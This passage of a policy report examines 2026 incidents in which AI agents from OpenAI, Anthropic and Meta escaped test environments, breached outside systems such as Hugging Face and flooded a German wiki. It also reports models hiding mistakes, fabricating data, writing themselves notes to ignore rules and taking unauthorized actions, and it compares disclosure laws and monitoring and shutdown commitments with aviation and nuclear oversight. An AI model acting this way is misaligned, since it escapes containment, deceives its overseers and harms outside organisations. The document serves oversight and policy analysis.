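A careful reader could have foreseen the general kind of failure. METR had reported in May that agents routinely overstepped their limits on hard tasks, and developers had said that they ran hacking tests with reduced safeguards. But the companies had not disclosed the facts needed to foresee the specific failures. OpenAI had not disclosed that its monitors skipped these evaluations, or that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Outsiders also did not know that Anthropic was depending on a partner's configuration that nobody was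 verifying properly.

Some claims were too vague for the incidents to disprove. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI reported the escape and still described its tests as running in a "highly isolated environment". Meta had published no monitoring figures that its incident could contradict.

The claim that most clearly proved wrong was Anthropic's July explanation of what Claude had believed. Anthropic gave it after the incidents, and it was specific enough for the company to test and then retract. This reflects fairly well on Anthropic, but it is also a reason to treat a company's first account of its model's motives as provisional, particularly if it relies on the model's own reasoning.

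### The cases OpenAI had not reported

OpenAI's long August account left out at least one episode. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

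OpenAI delivered 11 days later with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it calls voluntary, and six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) summarised them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *AI Guardrails Are the New Black* (Hunter, 2026) highlighted a research model that wrote itself a note to stop following the rules, and another that uploaded files to the internet so that it could later cite them as evidence. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally.

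The six reports are useful evidence of how models behave, but not of how often they behave that way, because readers don't know how many cases OpenAI considered and left out. The wiki episode became known because the agents wrote on a public website whose edit history survived. Outsiders would have had no similar way to find an episode that stayed within OpenAI's own network.

### Slowing down training

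Both companies also slowed their own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18) attributed its slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and concern about Astra's hacking ability. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also shifting resources towards safety.

The Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Some of that work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

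Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) described it as the second of the leading AI companies to disclose such a pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that the company also renewed its call for the whole field to slow down.

Outsiders can't confirm either pause. 刘 quoted readers who called OpenAI's security work a black box, and others who asked whether "paused for safety" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. The suspicion may be unfair, but a company could easily address it by letting an outside evaluator compare its computing records with the dates it announced.

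SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of a story in The Verge, reports a further halt. It says that OpenAI had stopped all training, evaluation and tool use involving its top models from September 20, after a sandboxed model reached the internet. If the summaries are right, OpenAI had another containment failure less than a month after its August account. The halt also suggests that the company had become much more willing to stop work than it was in June.

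### What the companies promised

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For Astra-class models, the rule also covers all other tool use. A claim to monitor all such runs is better than a claim to monitor "many", because a single unmonitored run would contradict it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

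OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitoring of this type of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform in the next incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the on-call staff did not do so in June.

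OpenAI's new response rules address that second problem. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. For the most severe alerts, responders are then expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps work, the pause should come about an hour after detection.

This is the closest OpenAI has come to publishing a containment plan, because it includes a trigger, a deadline and a default action, but it is still incomplete. OpenAI has promised to clarify in its AI Safety Incident Response Plan who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but hasn't published those names or roles. In August, it was still developing tools to halt tests across the company and to shut them down automatically if nobody answers an alert.

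| Promise | Company | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor all training and evaluation above a set capability level | OpenAI | Compare a full list of runs with the monitoring logs |
| Alert within 30 minutes, then pause unless the alarm is false | OpenAI | Inspect the times of alerts and pauses, or plant a test case |
| Define who can stop and restart a run | OpenAI | Read the response plan, if OpenAI publishes it |
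| Require outside testers to verify isolation and monitor tests live | Anthropic | Ask the testers |
| Publish regular accounts of unexpected model behaviour | Anthropic and OpenAI | Watch for publications, and for cases that others find first |
| Investigate the incident | Meta | Nothing specific to check |

The public can fully check very few of these disclosures. Checking most of them requires access to logs, and the companies choose who gets it. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Before that, on August 26, METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the behaviour of OpenAI's models.

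Promises to publish something by a given date are the exception, because anyone can check them. On July 30, Anthropic said it would release a lightly redacted transcript of the malicious-package case within a week. It announced the transcript's release in the assessment published after August 31. Unless an earlier version had appeared, Anthropic missed its deadline by more than three weeks.

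## What laws and public pledges require companies to disclose

Anthropic faced no penalty for publishing that transcript late, because it had set the deadline itself. Governments now set some deadlines by law. California's have applied since January 1, 2026, New York's and some of Illinois's start on January 1, 2027, and the EU has its own. These laws mostly require companies to describe their controls and report certain failures. None specifies how much agent activity a company must monitor or how quickly it must be able to shut an agent down.

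### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. The year before, he had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of the same law. SB 53 omits some of SB 1047's provisions, including a containment rule that would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down fully.

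SB 53 puts its main duties on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), they must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. The framework must explain how the company manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

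Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. They don't have to publish one for a model they use only internally, but they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Four kinds of event count:

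- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

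By these definitions, the companies probably did not have to report most of what happened in the summer of 2026. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth definition might apply, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. The reporting deadline also runs from discovery, so a company does not miss it by being slow to notice an incident.

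The public sees little of what companies report to the state. California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. Companies can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

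The most useful part of SB 53 for an outside reader may be its ban on false statements. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban can cover blog posts as well as the documents the law requires, so a false claim to monitor "most" internal use could be illegal, although a claim that vague would be hard to prove false. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This exemption would probably have protected Anthropic if it had described its biological classifier as working during the eleven-month gap.

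Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can sue, for penalties of up to $1 million. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives the same figure. The law also extends whistleblower protections, which could matter more than the fine because employees can see logs that outsiders usually can't.

### Why a weak framework can comply

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company decide what to promise in it. Suppose one developer promises to monitor 95 percent of its internal agents' activity but monitors only 90 percent, while another promises 5 percent and monitors 5 percent. Only the first has broken its framework, although it monitors 18 times the share of activity that the second does.

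The duty still has some value, because a company can be sued for not doing what it said it would, and it must explain itself when it weakens a promise. But the duty also makes it safer for companies to make modest promises, such as Anthropic's commitment only to disclose the state of its controls.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its own framework required at the "High" level of cyber capability. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the requirement as covering only models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised in the framework, and SB 53 does not determine whether the model needed those safeguards.

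*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, examines how California should carry out the law after its first year. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims.

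According to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, California still needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report's summary mentions no fines or lawsuits under the law. The report's contributors know the subject unusually well, but not all of them are still disinterested. One now works at the California emergency office, another at Anthropic, and one of the advisers at OpenAI.

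### New York and Illinois

New York also moved from a standard of conduct to a duty to disclose. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she negotiated drop the prohibition and bring the act close to California's law. Lawmakers kept a reference to developers "taking due care" in the statement of intent of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but that phrase imposes no requirement a company could violate.

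New York will be more demanding than California in two respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident instead of 15 days, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. That office could require much better evidence than the act does. According to IRMI, an insurance research publisher, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. A company could meet these requirements without disclosing how long it took to notice the incident or whether its staff could stop the model. Members of the public can also file reports, so outsiders such as the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki would have an official place to send their evidence.

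Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement is in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to BillTrack50.

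The audits could produce the first verified results about control that a US law requires. A competent auditor with access to the logs should notice a broken monitor that people scoring public documents would miss. But a compliance audit only checks whether a developer did what it promised, so a developer that promised to monitor 5 percent of activity would pass if it did so.

Illinois's framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Incident reporting starts a year earlier, with the same 72-hour deadline as in New York, and developers will also send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws are now similar enough to amount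 to a national standard, because developers will deploy their models in all three states. If so, the gaps in California's incident definitions could apply nationally too.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta.

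The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it sends a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The report must cover the risks, the safeguards, any outside evaluations and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company chooses its own criteria for "acceptable", but it commits not to proceed with a model that fails them. Signatories also commit to protect model weights against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. This commitment is closer to a containment standard than anything in the three state laws.

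The European deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt, so this category fits the summer's attacks much better than California's definitions do. But the duties apply only to models on the European market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

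EU rules do not necessarily give the public more information than California's do, because signatories to the EU's Code of Practice publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models itself. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

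### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the nearest thing to a legal requirement for containment. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, before that statement.

The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. They would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider a graduated response, in which a company might first slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities or move the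 services that depend on it to a backup.

If the Secretary determined that a serious incident had occurred, the government could order a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. An appeal would not suspend the order. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

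The bill covers some incidents that SB 53 leaves out. These include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from a monitor, even if nobody was harmed. The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

But the definition excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is where all the attacks disclosed in July and August began. The government could argue that agents loose on the internet were no longer part of the test, particularly since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. A company could argue the opposite, so it would be better for the bill to settle the question explicitly.

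The bill also doesn't require a company to demonstrate a shutdown before an emergency, and it sets no maximum time for completing one. These omissions matter because OpenAI stopped the last version of its model ten days after staff began halting tests. A company could have every switch the bill lists and still not know about all the copies it needs to turn off. Freedom of information laws would not cover what companies submit, so the public would learn little. However, the department would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards and report to Congress on any order it gave.

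Other bills are before Congress. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) mentions Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, from late June, and the FRONTIER AI Act from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte.

### The White House Accord

Companies made public pledges about safety before any of these laws existed. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so at least eight of the 20 had not kept the pledge by then.

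The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more specific about control. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.) The two-page text, which Mascellino (2026) summarises in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, asks each company for four layers of oversight:

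1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

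The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to activity that the release-based rules miss. The second layer might have caught the faulty test configuration behind Anthropic's incidents. But the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms the same way.

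In October the administration's new AI task force also told companies to report rogue behaviour, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the directive was a response to an Anthropic model submitting visa applications during testing.

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable that it had agreed with the six companies. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, now appears on the list in xAI's place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines:

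| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

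Anyone will be able to check in January whether the roadmaps exist. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could set them very low and meet that deadline with a document nobody outside the company reads. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells accredited AI assurance asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm would gain from an accreditation requirement, but the question is a good one when each company hires its own auditor.

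### The rules side by side

| Rule | What companies disclose | To whom | By when | How it is checked | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, internal-use summaries, critical incidents | Framework to the public, the rest to the state | Framework yearly, summaries usually every three months, incidents in 15 days | State officials and whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
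| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Framework to the public, the rest to the state | Incidents in 72 hours | New state office that can add rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Much the same, plus audit results | The public and the state | Incidents in 72 hours, framework and audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
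| EU AI Act and Code | Framework, model report, serious incidents | AI Office, with some public summaries | Model report before EU release, incidents in 2 to 15 days | AI Office can demand information and test models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Covered incidents | Homeland Security | 15 days | Audit or inspection after a shutdown order | $2 million a day, or $20 million for emergency violations |
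| White House Accord | Roadmap for safety controls | The public | December 31, 2026 | Auditor that the company hires | None |

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The largest developers would barely notice it. A daily fine of $20 million would cost the smaller company 4 percent of its annual revenue each day, and would probably get a much larger company's attention.

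### Standards or disclosure

The case for mandatory standards starts from the fact that no law guarantees a developer can shut down its own system. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act make this argument in a statement from the Office of Congressman Lieu and say Congress should act before a crisis forces it to. They also argue that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in markets where mistakes are expensive. That is probably partly true, but the market doesn't reward shutdown tools strongly enough, since OpenAI was still developing its company-wide ones in August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

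The main argument for requiring disclosure is that governments are uncertain which rules will work. Ziosi and the Carnegie authors describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may entrench ineffective rules if it acts too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. Requiring companies to disclose what they know produces evidence for better rules later. Newsom presented SB 53 as protecting the public while encouraging innovation. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he offered the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework.

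This is a strong argument against writing a particular monitor or catch rate into law. Anthropic and OpenAI both rebuilt much of their monitoring within weeks over the summer, and a rule written in 2025 could easily have required them to keep the older methods. The argument is weaker against requiring a company to show that it can find and stop all its own agents, because it is hard to imagine evidence that would make that requirement unnecessary.

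Disclosure laws also produce evidence only about events that companies must report. Under the current definitions, a developer whose agents escape a test and break into another company may not have to report it to California, so the state could wait a long time for the evidence it needs to write a better law. Extending the definitions to cover any unauthorised access to outside systems, including during tests, would fix much of this problem without setting any technical standards.

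## What aviation, nuclear power and medicine publish before and during operation

In the United States, a company must satisfy a federal agency with evidence before it can sell an airliner, run a reactor or market a high-risk implant, and the agency publishes part of what it learns. Frontier AI developers need no such approval before they use a model internally, so they decide for themselves what evidence is good enough.

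### Aviation

A type certificate is the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of an aircraft design. The FAA's *How it Works* describes a seven-phase process that begins with a briefing on the proposed aircraft and ends with one certificate for the design and another for production. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to show that the design meets every applicable requirement.

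When an aircraft has new features that the existing requirements do not cover, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the FAA write "special conditions", which are safety standards for that one product. A similar power would suit AI well, because a regulator could set requirements for a new kind of agent without waiting for a legislature.

The public sees fairly little of this evidence. The FAA's *Type Certification*, an internal order, gives the agency's offices 30 days to submit an updated data sheet for posting online. The sheet lists details such as the approved engines, weights and speed limits. Most of the drawings, test reports and safety analyses behind it remain the manufacturer's confidential property.

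The closest AI counterpart is the system card, which usually includes more public information about testing than a data sheet does. But a type certificate is close to a verified result because an outside authority has accepted the manufacturer's evidence, whereas a company that publishes a system card has judged its own evidence. The card's claims about control are mostly stated practices, with some measured results.

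Airworthiness directives are more useful to outsiders. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to affect other aircraft of the same type. A directive describes the problem, identifies the affected aircraft and states what owners must do and by when. It is public and legally binding, and it can cover a component, such as an engine, on any aircraft that uses it.

Anthropic's August instructions to its outside testers are the nearest AI equivalent. They describe a fault and a remedy, but they are a stated practice and bind only Anthropic's own partners. Irregular built the test environments involved in both Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, but no authority could order all of its customers to check their configurations.

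### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators had approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain the software. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it on two flights, and the crashes killed 346 people.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, treats the case as a lesson about independent oversight, because the FAA had let Boeing check much of its own aircraft. That was a serious weakness, but the omission from the manuals was a separate failure.

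In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how widely MCAS could operate. The group removed MCAS from its training report, and the manuals and training materials for US airlines left it out too. (A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.) Other Boeing staff had told the FAA engineers assessing the design about MCAS's wider operating range, but neither the training group nor the pilots had this information.

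Even a public directive can be too vague. After the first crash, the FAA told crews how to respond if the nose kept pitching down but did not name MCAS, and the second crash happened four months later.

A frontier developer could make a similar mistake despite publishing a good risk report. An on-call engineer who gets an alert needs to know which agents have no monitoring and who can stop them. Giving a regulator the risk assessment won't help an engineer who hasn't seen it.

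### The nuclear safety analysis report

An applicant must submit a safety analysis report before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* sets out what the report must contain for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. The report must be detailed enough for the NRC to reach a final conclusion on every safety question it has to settle before issuing the licence.

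For one calculation, the applicant must assume a serious accident in which the reactor, running at full power, releases radioactive material from its core into the containment building. The applicant then works out the dose to a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area, using a containment leak rate that it expects to be able to demonstrate. The dose must not exceed 25 rem, five times the annual limit for US nuclear workers, in any two-hour period. Further out, the dose must not exceed 25 rem over the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass.

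An applicant cannot pass this test by arguing that the accident is unlikely. The nuclear calculation in effect sets the probability (*P*) in Anthropic's August risk formula to 1 and requires the harm that gets past the safeguards (*H* × *U*) to stay below a fixed limit. An AI version would assume that a model is already trying to sabotage the company and estimate how much harm would get past the safeguards. Nuclear applicants must also submit a probabilistic risk assessment, so the NRC sees estimates of how likely accidents are.

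The report must include the plant's emergency plans, its operating limits and its allocation of responsibilities and authority. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparable account of who can stop an internal agent.

The public can read much of this material with the sensitive parts removed. For example, the NRC's online library includes Constellation's *Final Safety Analysis Report (FSAR) 2025 (Redacted Version)* (2025). STP Nuclear Operating Company, the operator of a Texas plant, sent the NRC redacted and complete copies of its *Updated Final Safety Analysis Report Revision 18* (2016), along with a summary of the changes since the last update two years earlier. Operators must protect their physical and cyber security plans from disclosure.

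Anthropic's risk reports, the AI counterpart, contain stated practices and some measured results, but no regulator has to accept their conclusions before Anthropic uses a model. When a published nuclear safety analysis is redacted, the NRC still holds the complete version and can send inspectors to compare it with the plant. California only requires AI developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years.

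### Public ratings of running plants

The NRC's *ROP Framework* explains the Reactor Oversight Process, the agency's system for monitoring operating plants. Every quarter, operators submit figures on such things as unplanned shutdowns and performance in emergency drills. The NRC posts the figures online, rated green, white, yellow or red in order of increasing concern. Its inspectors check that the figures are accurate, and the agency publishes their inspection reports.

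The NRC also publishes the thresholds at which a plant's drill rating changes: it turns white if the plant's score falls below 90 percent and yellow below 70 percent. *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, from Nuclear Engineering International, lists 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top performance category for 2025 and the other five in the second.

Security is an exception. The NRC tells the public only whether a security finding or indicator is green or worse than green, although it also gives Congress combined results from its security inspections. This is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and the authorities get the details.

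Anthropic's coverage figures and catch rates are the closest AI counterpart to these indicators. They are measured results, but no inspector routinely checks them, and no threshold determines when a low figure calls for action. They are also hard to compare over time, because readers can't be sure that Anthropic's figures of 10 and 25 percent for its coding agents measure the same thing.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for their internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers could report coverage and catch rates on the same schedule, provided they kept the definitions constant.

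Nuclear oversight is becoming less demanding. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes changes that cut baseline inspection hours by 38 percent. The agency justifies the cut by the industry's improved performance. Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low safety significance. If published findings fall over the next few years, part of the drop will be due to the new rules rather than safer plants.

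Future changes to reactor oversight may be harder for outsiders to see. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that NRC staff can now make many of them after informing the commissioners in notes that the agency does not always release. But one of the year's revisions could be a good model for AI. If a plant itself finds and reports a problem of low to moderate significance, the finding no longer counts towards stricter oversight, which gives operators less reason to hide it. The problem still gets a follow-up inspection, so they still have to fix it.

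### Graded emergency exercises

The closest match to testing an AI containment plan is the emergency exercise that each nuclear plant holds every two years. Under *Exercises* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the exercises that plants hold jointly with state and local governments, while the NRC evaluates the plant's own response. The NRC publishes the dates in its *Emergency Exercise Schedule*.

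Inspectors following the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) watch how plant staff classify the simulated emergency, notify outside authorities and recommend protective action. Staff must notify the authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The inspectors do not disclose any weaknesses they saw until the plant has completed its own critique and senior managers have reviewed it, so that they can judge whether the plant can find its own mistakes. In a 2021 version of the procedure, the NRC told inspectors to record a failure to comply if the plant missed a weakness.

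The procedure also guards against exercises that are too easy. Inspectors can seek a repeat if the plant reused a scenario that the same staff had recently practised, or if the scenario gave staff no chance to demonstrate key skills. They watch for exercise controllers who prompt the participants. They don't treat one success as proof that a plant has solved an old problem, because a particularly well-drilled team might have been on duty.

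FEMA's evaluations of exercises at nuclear plants reach the public within months. Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2026) announced an exercise at the Peach Bottom plant in the last week of April, with a public meeting on preliminary findings on May 1. FEMA had 90 days to send its evaluation to the NRC and planned to publish the final report after about 120 days. An earlier example is FEMA's *After Action Report R.E. Ginna Nuclear Power Plant*, on a 2019 exercise in New York.

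Published assessments can be blunt. The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of the 2025 Full-Scale Emergency Management Exercise* (2026) covers the Savannah River Site, which is a federal nuclear site, not a power plant. In the exercise, a contractor failed to reconsider its protective measures, including whether to evacuate people from the most dangerous area, as the simulated hazards changed. The assessors concluded that the site could respond to hazards, but that significant weaknesses could impair its response to a real emergency.

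The table compares the nuclear exercises with what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed.

| Feature | Nuclear plant exercise | Nearest AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every two years, on a public schedule | None found |
| Time limit | 15 minutes to notify outside authorities | OpenAI aims to alert its own staff within 30 minutes |
| Outside assessor | NRC for the plant, FEMA for the surrounding area | METR and Redwood Research, for monitoring only |
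| Response to a poor test | NRC can require a repeat | None found |
| Public result | FEMA report after about four months | OpenAI's account of a real incident |

OpenAI's 30-minute target is a stated intention, and the tests by METR and Redwood Research verified only that outsiders could defeat parts of the monitoring. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Both companies have stopped real work, so their stop authority is more than a claim, but neither has published evidence that it can stop a misbehaving agent quickly and on demand, with an outsider timing the response.

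Nuclear plants also face mock armed attacks, which resemble METR's attempts to defeat AI monitors. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plants will run these drills themselves after 2028, while the NRC observes and still chooses the target. The NRC is also dropping labels such as "effective" and "ineffective". One of its directors argues that this will make both sides concentrate on learning instead of winning. He may be right, but a clear result also lets outsiders know whether the defence held. METR's descriptions of "several" weaknesses make it similarly hard for outsiders to judge the result.

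In July the NRC (2026) proposed a further change that would let every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date for the final rule.

### Medical devices and clinical trials

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a high-risk medical device, it publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind its decision. The summary describes the device, the laboratory and clinical studies, and the known adverse effects. Manufacturing details and much of the full application stay confidential.

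For many lower-risk devices, the company only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The public then gets a shorter summary or a promise that the company will supply safety information on request. Each new product may differ only slightly from the previous one, but the differences can add up, which is also a concern for AI.

System cards are the AI counterpart to device summaries, and often contain measured results from many tests. Unlike device summaries, they don't come with a regulator's decision about the evidence. Readers also can't tell whether the company ran other tests and left out the results.

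Clinical trial registration helps with that last problem. The law requires sponsors to register certain trials publicly and submit the results, generally within a year of the trial's primary completion date. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that this duty covers good and bad results, whether or not the product is approved. A registration initially shows only what the sponsor intends to do, but after the deadline anyone can see if the results are missing.

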